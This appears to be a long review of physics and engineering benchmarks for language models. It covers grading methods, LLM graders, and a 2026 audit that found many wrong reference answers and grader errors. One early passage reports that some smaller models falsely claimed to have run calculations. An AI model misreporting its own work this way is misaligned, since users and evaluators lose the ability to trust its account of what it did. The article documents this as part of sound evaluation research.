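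The remaining failures often involved long chains of mixed units, or reactions in which the model lost track of a conserved quantity. Models also confused radius with diameter and used empirical formulas outside their valid range. To test this last error, the researchers changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method no longer worked. The weakest configuration failed 36% of the altered problems whose original versions it had solved, and the strongest failed 3%.

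The abstract says that "even frontier models remain weak" when conditions rule out a familiar method, but a 3% failure rate hardly supports that for the best model. The rate may still understate the weakness, because the researchers kept an altered problem only if a strong model could solve it.

One problem shows how a model can go wrong with tabulated data. The solver must work out how a plume of gas spreads on a completely overcast night, using Turner's published spreading coefficients. GPT-5.5 labelled its coefficients as Turner's but calculated with Briggs's. A DeepSeek model treated the air as stable because it was night, although heavy cloud makes it neutral. Only two of 48 attempts succeeded. Ran and colleagues treat the problem as an illustration and leave it out of their statistics on the limits of strong models.

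Some responses also included false claims that the model had run a calculation. The researchers confirmed ten such cases, all from smaller models. They searched only for particular wording, so there may have been more.

The study also found that models scored 12 to 27 points higher on questions from another atmospheric benchmark when they chose from four options than when they computed the answer. This comparison corrects for guessing and excludes questions with faulty reference answers.

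### Undergraduate and Olympiad problems with diagrams

In *PhysUniBench*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) report language models' scores on 3,304 undergraduate physics problems, each with a diagram. They first released the set in June 2025 and later added results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. On the 2,057 open-ended questions, GPT-5 scored 51.6% and GPT-5.2 59.7%.

Wang and colleagues removed easy questions, so these percentages don't show what share of ordinary diagram problems a model can solve. They had Qwen2.5-VL-72B attempt every question 16 times and discarded those it always got right. They turned the 1,247 it never got right into multiple-choice questions, with its wrong answers as the other options. Any question with a faulty reference answer also tends to end up in the multiple-choice part, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong every time.

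GPT-5 scored 63.6% on the multiple-choice questions and GPT-5.2 scored 55.5%, although GPT-5.2 did better on the open-ended ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.9%, about what guessing would give, and did no better on the easiest questions than on the hardest. If the model lacked knowledge of physics, its scores would normally fall as the questions got harder, so the program more likely misread its choices.

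*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026), which is by a different team from UGPhysics, uses harder problems. Its 11,586 Olympiad-level problems come from the training materials of 15 prize-winning secondary-school students. Of 18 models, xAI's Grok-4.2 scored highest with 33.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 28.1% and o3-mini with 26.2%. The human score was 48.5%, but a typical contestant would not get this score, because two or three trained students attempted each problem and Xu and colleagues kept only the best result.

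o3-mini is the surprise here. It can't read images, so it worked from the text alone, and it still beat GPT-5.2 (24.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (21.8%), which received the diagrams. Gemini 3 Pro had also earned full marks on the mechanics and electromagnetism diagrams in the London study by Donaldson and colleagues. An inability to read figures is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores on PhysElite. Four models that appear in both benchmarks point the same way.

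| Model | Received figures | PhysUniBench, open-ended | PhysElite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 59.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Yes | 32.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 31.2% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 16.9% | 17.0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which saw no figures on either benchmark, scored about half as much as GPT-4o on PhysUniBench but beat it on PhysElite. The most likely explanation is that more of the PhysUniBench problems are impossible to solve without their diagrams, while many Olympiad problems describe the set-up in words and are hard for other reasons.

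Both sets also provide some evidence that optics remains a weak subject for models released well after April 2025. On the open-ended part of PhysUniBench, optics was the lowest-scoring of eight subjects for both GPT-5 (44.6%) and GPT-5.2 (49.3%). On PhysElite, it was the lowest of five for Grok-4.2 and GPT-5.2, and the second lowest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The students did best in optics, with 57.3%, so the optics problems were not simply harder. The multiple-choice part of PhysUniBench doesn't show the same weakness.

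### Replacing a figure with a written description

If a model can do the physics but can't read the drawing, a good description in words should help. Wan and colleagues had a model draft a description of each figure in SoM-1K, which experts then corrected. For one beam that extends past its second support, the description gives the type of each support, the position of each load and the length of the overhang, which is half the main span. The original problem text omits that length. If the overhang were as long as the main span, the end load would rotate the tip nearly three times as far.

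Descriptions raised the accuracy of the models that could read images. For Doubao and GPT-4o, adding the figure to the description made little further difference. Wan and colleagues chart the accuracy for each prompt but do not state the size of the gain in their text. For 100 problems that no model solved, they report how often a model's first mistake was a misreading. For Qwen-VL, this share fell from 34% with only the figure to 6% with only the description. It fell from 19% to 3% for Doubao and from 10% to 2% for GPT-4o.

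Since every model failed all 100 problems, these results can't show how many answers the descriptions corrected. They do show that models that no longer misread the problem still made later errors, most often because they lacked engineering knowledge. The highest scores on the benchmark are also weak evidence that descriptions work better than images. Qwen-plus and DeepSeek-R1 can't read images, so nobody could test them with the figures, and experts had already interpreted the figures for them.

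Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, replacing the figures with captions written by GPT-4o. Accuracy rose whether the captions were short, medium or long, though here too the size of the gain appears only in a chart. GPT-4o is weaker at physics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its captions probably didn't reveal solutions, but they could still hint at what matters in a figure. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether a written description would still help a newer model.

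### Errors of seeing and errors of physics

Published error counts only partly separate misread diagrams from other errors. Wang and colleagues sorted 212 of GPT-4o's wrong answers in mechanics and found calculation errors in 61.8%, faulty logic in 17.9%, misunderstood problems in 16.0% and missing knowledge in 12.7%. Some answers had two labels. The study had no label for misread diagrams, so it probably counted them as misunderstood problems, along with misread text.

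Xu and colleagues did the same for 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading the set-up ("physical perception") | 31% |
| Wrong or misapplied physical law | 25% |
| Algebra | 18% |
| Unfinished solution | 13% |
| Geometry or reading of the figure | 8% |
| Arithmetic, substitution or units | 6% |

Despite its name, the first category covers misread text as well as visual errors. One of the paper's examples is a proof about black-body radiation that needs no figure. The model used the law for total energy when the question was about the peak of the spectrum, which is a physics error. Visual errors therefore make up between a few per cent and 39% of these failures, and probably well under 39%.

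Two further experiments on PhysElite support the lower end of that range. In one, Xu and colleagues gave six models an extra diagram from the solution, showing an intermediate step, and answer accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.7 points. In the other, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a Python interpreter on 400 problems, and its score rose by 15 points. Those problems had a higher share of numerical answers than the full set, which would favour a calculating tool, but the gain is still large for a change that adds no visual information.

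### Checks on the answers, and the gap at graduate level

The environmental-science study has the most thorough checks on its reference answers, although its own team carried them out. Its results also show why agreement between models isn't enough to confirm an answer. On one problem about effective gravity, 27 of 48 attempts gave the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have made that value the reference answer.

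The other teams mainly checked that they had copied their sources correctly. For SoM-1K, lecturers and teaching assistants corrected scanning errors in textbook solutions, but the paper does not describe anyone re-deriving the answers. Wang and colleagues describe their problems as human-verified but do not report an error rate. Xu and colleagues re-examined 800 PhysElite problems and found no errors in transcription, translation or solution steps. This is hard to reconcile with a sample solution in their paper, for three masses sliding along spirals, which equates an expression with a coefficient of about 2.07 to one with a coefficient of 3.083.

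There is little evidence on graduate-level engineering. Wasiq and colleagues call their problems graduate-level, but the five subjects they cover are standard in undergraduate degrees, and the only models they tested were a small open model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wan and colleagues leave the typical graduate subjects of structural dynamics, plasticity and nonlinear mechanics to future work. MechReason draws on research papers, but answering a question about a published figure is different from carrying out an engineering analysis from the start. The 43 open-ended tasks in EngiBench are the closest to professional work, and the strongest models tested on them, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025.

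## How physics answers are graded

Graders usually accept a number if it is within a set percentage of the reference answer, and a formula if it is algebraically equal to the reference. A person or a language model judges whether an explanation matches. All of these methods can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and loosening a rule to reject fewer right answers tends to make it accept more wrong ones.

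### Numbers within a tolerance

A program accepts a numerical answer if its difference from the reference answer, divided by the reference answer, is within a set tolerance. Ran and colleagues used a tolerance of 5% in their environmental-science study.

A fixed tolerance can lead a grader to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Suppose a problem asks for the period of a 1 m pendulum released from 40°, an angle too large for the textbook formula T = 2π√(L/g) to be accurate. The true period is 2.07 s. The textbook formula gives 2.01 s, which is 3% too low, but a 5% tolerance accepts it even though the problem was meant to require more than that formula. A 1% tolerance rejects that answer, but also rejects a correct calculation rounded to 2.1 s. A 2% tolerance would get both cases right, but other problems would need other values, and benchmarks such as *UGPhysics* apply the same tolerance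 to every problem.

UGPhysics uses a 1% tolerance and makes an unusual allowance for units. The grading program puts each number in scientific notation and ignores the power of ten. This correctly matches 0.055 s with 55 ms, but it would also match 5.5 s with 550 s. Conversions by other factors, such as minutes to seconds, still fail.

### Formulas compared by algebra

A correct formula can take many forms, so graders use computer algebra to compare them. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, describe a typical sequence:

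1. The program finds the boxed answer and strips out formatting commands.
2. It translates the answer into an expression in SymPy, a free computer algebra library.
3. It simplifies the response and the reference answer separately, treating every symbol as positive.
4. It tests whether the two are equal, by further simplification and by numerical checks.

Assuming symbols are positive lets the program reduce √(x²) to x. It also makes the program treat |q| and q as equal, even when the charge q may be negative.

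More serious mistakes can happen before the algebra starts. Feng and colleagues give an example from PHYSICS in which one equation was hc²/(λ + δ) = E and the reference was hc/(λ + δ) = E. Their program kept only the right side of each equation, compared E with E, and reported a match. The left sides differ by a factor of c, so the program accepted a wrong formula, although Feng and colleagues call the two equations equivalent.

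An algebra program also compares formulas without using the relations between symbols given in the problem. In one UGPhysics example, the reference answer contains hν and the response contains E₂ − E₁. The problem defines these as the same energy, so the response is right, but the program treats them as unrelated. Physicists often leave out constants such as ħ, so UGPhysics removes physical constants from both formulas before comparing them. This would presumably also let through an answer with the wrong power of ħ.

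### Partial credit for similar formulas

All-or-nothing marking treats a wrong coefficient and a wrong theory alike. PHYBench therefore also reports an Expression Edit Distance (EED) score, which gives partial credit to a formula that resembles the reference answer. The program represents each formula as a tree whose nodes are numbers, symbols, functions and operations. It finds the smallest number of nodes to insert, delete or change in order to turn one tree into the other, then divides by the number of nodes in the reference tree. If the result is r, the score is:

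- 100 if r = 0;
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6;
- 0 if r is 0.6 or more.

In one PHYBench problem, the tension in a string is 2mg + 4mv₀²/l. As written, this formula makes a tree of 14 nodes. A response with 2 in place of 4 has one wrong node, so r = 1/14 and the score is about 53. The same mistake lowers the score more in a shorter formula, to 40 if the tree has five nodes.

The penalty for omitting a whole term is reduced if the term is large. Inserting or deleting a block of x nodes counts as 5 + 0.6(x − 5) edits when x is greater than 5, so leaving out a 15-node term counts as 11 edits instead of 15. Qiu and colleagues introduced this rule for answers such as an electric potential with several physically distinct terms, where a solver may get all but one right.

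The score does not depend on whether an answer makes physical sense. Writing v₀³ instead of v₀² in the tension formula also gets one node wrong and scores about 53, although the result no longer has the dimensions of a force. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check on units.

The program can also mark a correct answer wrong, as it did in the rope-tension problem. Ansari and colleagues report that P/(3√6) scored zero on both EED and plain accuracy, although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. The program is supposed to simplify both formulas before comparing them, and SymPy reduces these two to the same expression, so the error probably happened before that step. PHYBench gives zero for any error in formatting, translation or calculation, so a correct answer that the program can't read also scores zero. Physicists who re-marked part of the benchmark found that grader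 errors were common.

Qiu and colleagues saw such failures especially often in distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones. This may help explain why the 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 32% on UGPhysics but under 3% on PHYBench.

EED scores are higher than accuracy and are easy to misread as percentages of problems solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an EED score of 49.5 but solved 36.9% of the problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 27.5 and solved 10.7%. The students in the human baseline scored 70.4 and solved 61.9%.

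According to Qiu and colleagues, 500 problems graded with partial credit (EED) are as informative as about 1,500 marked right or wrong. Their calculation divides each model's uncertainty by its score, so a grading method that raises every score appears more efficient even if the uncertainty stays the same. GPT-4o's uncertainty was slightly larger under EED than under right-or-wrong marking (1.11 points against 1.04), yet by this calculation EED was more than four times as efficient for that model.

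A better test of partial credit is whether it makes two models easier to tell apart. It did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, where the gap between their scores grew from 0.75 to 1.3 times its uncertainty. It made little difference for o4-mini at high effort and DeepSeek-R1, where the gap was about 1.8 times its uncertainty with or without partial credit.

### A version for more kinds of answer

*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind PhysUniBench) adapts the method to 520 problems in condensed matter physics, mostly at graduate level. Its Scalable Expression Edit Distance (SEED) keeps PHYBench's scoring formula but handles more types of answer. It moves all the terms of an equation to one side, averages the scores for the parts of a multi-part answer, and checks whether an interval includes its endpoints. For numbers, it converts units and allows for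 rounding.

In one example, the reference answer is an equation whose tree has 13 nodes. A response with one extra term takes one edit to correct and scores 60 − 100/13, or about 52. Another response replaces the whole left-hand side with zero, so it takes nine edits and scores 0. The original EED program gave both wrong equations full marks. Their right-hand sides were correct, so the program may have compared only those, as in the PHYSICS example. PHYBench avoids this problem by not allowing equations as answers.

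Wang and colleagues compared several graders with experts who had labelled each response right or wrong. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Grader | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| SEED | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 |
| xVerify, a smaller model trained to check answers | 0.51 |
| Fixed rules from OlympiadBench, a competition benchmark | 0.41 |

For this test, Wang and colleagues counted a response as correct only if its SEED score was 100. The high correlation is therefore evidence that SEED reads and compares formulas well, but not that its partial credit is accurate. They also designed SEED for the benchmark they tested it on, so it may do less well on answers written in other styles.

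### Rules first, then a language model

UGPhysics and PHYSICS both grade answers with rules first and turn to GPT-4o if the rules find no match. In UGPhysics, the rules depend on the type of answer. If a problem has several answers, one mismatch sends the whole response to GPT-4o, which judges all the answers together. Its prompt includes marking examples and instructions to watch for physical constants and equivalent quantities.

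In PHYSICS, GPT-4o takes over from SymPy. It receives the question, any figure and the two formulas, and returns true or false. It also grades explanations written in words.

In both systems, GPT-4o can accept a correct answer that the rules rejected, such as the one with E₂ − E₁ in place of hν. But it is never given the answers that the rules accepted, so it can't catch a wrong one, such as a UGPhysics answer that is out by a factor of ten. For formulas and numbers, the second stage can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it, even when GPT-4o misjudges an answer.

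The UGPhysics grader agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 randomly chosen responses, so its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%. For comparison, UGPhysics cites a 12% error rate for the grading of physics problems in OlympiadBench. A high agreement rate can also be misleading when most responses are wrong. If a model solves only 20% of the problems, a program that rejects every response agrees with a careful human 80% of the time.

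Feng and colleagues give no agreement rate for PHYSICS. They acknowledge that their grader may miss equivalent answers and that using GPT-4o introduces some subjectivity.

### Language models as markers

How well a language model marks physics depends heavily on the kind of work it is marking. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The models marked answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 771 questions from Durham University examinations and 1,151 questions from textbooks and English school examinations. They also marked 275 short essays and 1,400 scientific plots, which were a mixture of student and AI work.

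The researchers measured how far each model's marks were from human marks on average, as a share of the marks available. They also measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the responses in the same order as the humans did and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The second measure is necessary because a marker who gives every response close to the average mark can have a small error without telling good work from bad.

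The table shows the results of averaging all five models' marks.

| Work | Given to the models with the work | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | No solution | 22% | 0.70 |
| Textbook and school questions | No solution | 13% | 0.85 |
| Textbook and school questions | Correct solution | 8% | 0.89 |
| Textbook and school questions | False solution | 32% | 0.77 |
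| Essays | No guidance | 13% | 0.09 |
| Essays | Guidance and 25 marked essays | 3% | 0.03 |

With the marked essays, the models' average mark came close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays came no closer to the human ranking. The human markers hardly agreed on a ranking either. The average correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05, so the models had no reliable ranking to match. When marking plots, three models that could read images had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the human marks, though the models also saw the notebook leading up to each plot and the human markers did not.

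The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 make the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by doubling the main value, flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten. With these solutions, the models' average error on the 652 responses that humans had given full marks ranged from about 29% to 60%. In five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to a response that deserved full marks.

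Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models accepted the reference solution instead of checking the physics. The prompt encouraged this, since it instructed them to compare answers with the supplied solution and mark strictly. But benchmark graders typically work the same way, so a model that solves a problem correctly is likely to lose marks if the reference answer is wrong.

Giving the grading models a correct solution mainly kept them from being too generous. Without it, all five models gave full marks to 13 responses that human graders had given zero. Providing the solution reduced the number of such cases to two. One of the 13 responses left out atmospheric pressure and so put the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool at 4.2 million newtons, when the reference answer was 28 million.

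The number of opposite mistakes rose slightly, from 9 to 12. In one case from the test without solutions, the question asked how much longer a 100 m football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The response was 9.361 yards and the textbook answer was 9.4. All five models gave the response zero, although it would have passed with a 1% tolerance.

The models may have been right to give one of the two remaining generous marks. The problem concerned a jug of wine with a cork 2 cm across. The reference answer was 5,760 N and the response was about 5,882 N, a difference of 2%. Yeadon and colleagues say that the response gave the force on the base of the jug instead of the force on the cork. But 5,760 N on a cork that small would mean a pressure of about 180 atmospheres, so the reference answer is probably the force on the base as well.

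These results probably understate what a model grader can do, because the models had to return a mark without writing out any working. In a pilot test, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step reduced its error. On the other hand, answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may contain more obvious mistakes than those by newer models.

### Panels of several graders

Averaging the marks from a panel of five models gave no better results than using the best single model, Claude Opus 4.5. On the university questions, the panel's average error was 21.6%, compared with 20.2% for Claude alone. On the textbook and school questions with correct solutions, the average errors were 8.3% for the panel and 6.5% for Claude. The panel's rank correlations were about the same as Claude's.

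The panel was more useful for finding doubtful marks. Yeadon and colleagues ranked the textbook and school questions by how much the models disagreed when they marked without a solution. The 20% with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total error. If a person marked these questions correctly, the average error on the rest would be 6.5%, about half the original 12.7%.

This worked less well on the university questions, where disagreement correlated only moderately with error (0.40). The correlation was very weak on plots (0.13) and negative on essays. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as the marks for the swimming pool and the football pitch.

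Human markers also disagree with each other. Three markers gave identical marks on 77% of the textbook and school questions, and three different marks on 3%. On average, one marker differed from the agreed mark by 5% of the marks available, so even a perfect model grader would appear to make some errors when compared with a single marker.

### One response under four marking schemes

The choice of grading scheme can matter more than the quality of the grader. Suppose an electron accelerates from rest through 10.0 kV and then enters a 10.0 mT magnetic field at right angles to its path. The question asks for (a) the kinetic energy, (b) the speed and (c) the radius of the path, and requires special relativity. A response uses Newtonian formulas throughout.

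| Part | Reference answer | Response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Kinetic energy | 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | None |
| (b) Speed | 5.85 × 10⁷ m/s | 5.93 × 10⁷ m/s | 1.5% |
| (c) Radius | 3.39 cm | 3.37 cm | 0.5% |

Part (a) is right because the kinetic energy is the charge times the voltage, with or without relativity. The other two answers are slightly off because the electron travels at about a fifth of the speed of light.

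An examiner might allot two marks to part (a) and four each to parts (b) and (c). In (b), two marks would be for the relativistic energy equation and two for solving it. In (c), two would be for relating the radius to the momentum, one for using the relativistic momentum, and one for a value consistent with the earlier working. The response would get 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 marks out of 10.

| Scheme | Score |
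|---|---|
| All three answers exact to three figures | 0% |
| All three answers within 5% | 100% |
| Fraction of parts exact to three figures | 33% |
| Mark scheme for the steps | 50% |

With a 1% tolerance, parts (a) and (c) would pass and (b) would fail, so the score would be 67% if each part counts equally and 0% if all three must be right. Only the mark scheme both credits the correct treatment of the magnetic force and penalizes the failure to use relativity. But its 50% score depends on how the examiner divides the ten marks, and the grader must be able to follow the working to award them.

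## What physicists found when they re-marked six benchmarks

Someone who knows the physics has to work through a benchmark's questions to find out how much wrong reference answers and grading mistakes lower a model's score. Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, did this for six benchmarks in September 2026. By published scores, the best models got at least half of graduate-level physics wrong, but physicists who used the models in their own work often reported good results.

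Three of the six benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, use existing exercises or questions much like them, which models may have seen in training. PRISM-Physics has 1,401 problems in seven fields, and the team drew a random 100 from those that don't need an image.

Experts wrote original questions for the other three:

- HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in many academic subjects from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It has 202 physics questions without images, which ask for a short answer or a choice from a list.
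- CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions in condensed matter theory, the study of how large numbers of particles behave together in solids and liquids.
- CritPt has 70 test problems, called challenges, which physicists based on their own research. The answers are private, and are usually long formulas or numbers with several decimals, which are hard to guess.

CritPt had the lowest scores of the expert-written sets. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported 5.7% for the best model, GPT-5 at high effort, and 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. Late that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% in a test by Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 35.7%. The top score had roughly quadrupled in a year, but the best model still seemed to fail nearly two-thirds of the problems.

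### Who reviewed the questions, and how

The reviewers used two procedures. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they examined questions whether or not a model had answered them correctly. They reviewed all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 56 of CritPt's 70, but lacked the time and specialists for the other 14. One expert in the relevant subfield reviewed each question. On CMT-Benchmark, reviewers were told to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They did not have CritPt's solutions, so they derived their own.

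For the other four benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question, stopping at the first accepted answer, and one attempt at each question from PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. It failed 250 of the 502 questions.

Reviewers gave each case one of three labels. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference answer. A grader error is a correct answer that the grader rejected. A benchmark error is a defect in the question or the reference answer. A missing assumption counted as a benchmark error only if the answer depended on it and a solver could not infer the intended assumption from the question.

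The benchmark label took precedence over the other two, so reviewers called a defective question a benchmark error even if the model had also made a mistake. The label therefore doesn't mean that the model's physics was right.

The team dropped defective questions from the four partly reviewed benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers repaired the question or its answer where they could and dropped only three questions in total.

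### What was wrong in 308 cases

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| Total | 356 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Benchmark errors make up 63% of the 308 cases, grader errors 31% and model errors 6%.

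Some of the defects take little physics to spot. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance, speed or timing. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between four stars asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The stored answer is −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

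A subtler question, in UGPhysics, is whether a mass on a spring can ever return to its equilibrium position faster if the damping is below the critical level. The stored answer is no, while GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered yes. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, but with less damping the mass can reach that position sooner and then swing past it.

Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both compare answers by fixed rules. In one PRISM-Physics problem, a diver's depth under water is (m/b) ln(1 + bV₀t/m). The model wrote the fraction inside the logarithm as (bV₀/m)t. The grader gave it zero, even though this expression and the model's other answers were all equivalent to the reference.

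The five-attempt rule removed most occasional mistakes on HLE-Physics and PHYBench before anyone reviewed them, but it kept questions on which any correct answer would be marked wrong. A model that solves a sound question half the time has only a 3% chance of failing it five times in a row. The 6% figure is therefore not the share of all wrong marks that were due to the model's own mistakes.

The total also includes 51 benchmark errors that reviewers found among all the questions they read in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, not only the rejected ones. The model may have received credit on some of the questions with these errors. Among the 250 rejected questions alone, 57% were benchmark errors, 38% grader errors and 5% model errors.

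### Two repaired questions

One CritPt repair is the one to the Kitaev honeycomb model, mentioned earlier. The challenge describes a small lattice, 3 cells by 2, with edges that wrap around. It asks how many lowest-energy states there are, how many of them belong to a class called flux-free, and what their energy is. The reviewer added this formula for the energy:

H = −Σₓ σᵢˣσⱼˣ − Σᵧ σᵢʸσⱼʸ − Σ_z σᵢᶻσⱼᶻ

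Each σ is a Pauli matrix, and each sum covers the pairs of neighbouring spins joined by one of the lattice's three kinds of link. The rest of the problem stayed the same. The formula settles the factor of four in the energy but does not help find the lowest-energy states, so the repair hardly makes the problem easier.

A CMT-Benchmark question needed a larger repair. It describes quantum spins in a magnetic field and asks which of four statements are true. Statement (c) said that the correlation between two spins vanishes exponentially with distance. The field gives every spin the same non-zero average, so the correlation levels off above zero and the statement is false. The reviewer changed it to refer to the "connected" correlation, which subtracts that average and does vanish. The reviewer also specified a one-dimensional chain and limited statement (b) to the case without the field component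 that causes the average.

The reference answer changed from (a) and (c) to (a), (b) and (c). GPT-5.6 Sol chose (a) and (b) on the original and all three on the repaired version, so it judged statement (c) correctly both times. The new wording removes part of the difficulty, since a solver no longer has to notice that the two kinds of correlation differ.

### Which of the higher scores came from dropping questions

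All six scores rose after correction, but for different reasons. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy. The fourth column shows the highest score the model could have reached if the team had only removed questions. It assumes that every answer originally marked correct was to a question the team kept.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Highest possible from dropping questions | Corrected score |
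|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 18% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 62% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 42% | 87.5% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, nearly all of the rise in scores comes from better grading, and dropping questions explains at most five points. Ansari and colleagues produced the corrected scores with a single model grader, using a prompt from Humanity's Last Exam. They don't report how often it makes mistakes, but the human verdicts on PHYBench suggest that it was not too lenient. Of the 87 questions that remained, PHYBench's own grader had accepted answers to 44, and reviewers restored answers to another 40. By this count, the model solved 84 questions within five attempts, while the new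 grader found 83 solved within four.

On HLE-Physics, the original grader accepted 382 of the model's 808 attempts (47%), and the new one accepted 365 of 464 (79%). The score rose even though the new grader accepted fewer answers, because the team had removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run.

The grader had already marked the model's answer correct at least once on 104 of the 116 remaining questions. The model was therefore almost certain to solve about 90% of them in at least one of four new attempts, and it solved 91%. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often answered correctly when the reference answer was wrong, so the dropped questions are not simply ones it can't do. This is a fair reason to remove them, but the 78.7% is still a score on questions selected largely by the model's earlier success. It gives little indication of how the model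 would do on sound versions of the other 86.

Humanity's Last Exam may have so many defective physics questions because of how its questions were selected. Artificial Analysis notes that they were selected partly by testing them on the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1. A question with a wrong reference answer easily passes this filter, because a model that solves it correctly appears to fail.

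CMT-Benchmark gives the best evidence that flawed questions made models look worse at physics than they are. The team kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same grader before and after repairing 29 of them, so the repairs account for almost all of the 26-point rise in scores. Claude Fable 5 gained 32 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28.

### Why the CritPt score rose from 32% to 87%

CritPt's result is the most striking among the expert-written sets, but also the hardest to check, because its two scores come from different tests. Artificial Analysis ran the first test, and CritPt's own server graded the answers. The audit team ran the second and graded the answers against its own solutions.

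Repairs to the questions account for little of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges in their original wording and 87.5% after repairs, on the 54 that the team kept.

The choice of challenges can't explain the difference either. The model's 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges represents 185 correct answers in 224 attempts. If it had failed every attempt at the 14 unreviewed challenges, it would still have scored 185 out of 280, or 66%, on the full set. The official server accepted 113 of 350 attempts. Even if all 113 were on the reviewed challenges, the official score on those would have been only 40%.

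The models on the original leaderboard had no tools, while GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with tools turned on. Tools could have raised its score a good deal, since they more than doubled GPT-5's score in 2025. But a large rise was possible without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in either test, and its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. If it had failed all 16 challenges missing from the corrected set, it would still have scored 42% on all 70.

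That leaves the official answers and the official grading. On the original leaderboard, the model solved the challenge and then rewrote its answer as code for the server to check, which could introduce errors. The server's rules may also have been too strict, or some private answers may have been wrong. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grading, because of what they saw on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

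Their evidence for this is indirect because they did not have the official answers to compare with their own solutions. Each solution came from one reviewer, who could use AI tools, and a reviewer who relied on a model might have repeated its mistake. The other models' scores make it unlikely that this happened often. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.2% against the same solutions, and Kimi K3, an open model, scored 66.7%. Models from different developers sometimes share a wrong answer, as they did on the effective-gravity problem in the environmental-science study, but it would be surprising if they did so on most of the challenges.

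CritPt is still useful for comparing models, because only the strongest score near the top of the scale. On the corrected version, the smaller open models GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B scored 40.3% and 28.2%.

### Corrections by other teams

CritPt v2, a later revision by the benchmark's creators and other physicists, corrects errors, typos and statements that left out necessary information. Artificial Analysis left 30 of the v2 problems, 43% of the set, out of its index because seven leading models always solved them. Each of those models must therefore have scored at least 43% on the full set, higher than any model's score on the original.

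This result is valuable because it comes from the authors' own server and answers. It can't show how much the corrections helped, because the new edition also lets models run Python. In November 2026, the authors supplied changes that made the grading more robust, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model. That fits the suspicion that grading had been part of the problem.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the other 40 problems in November.

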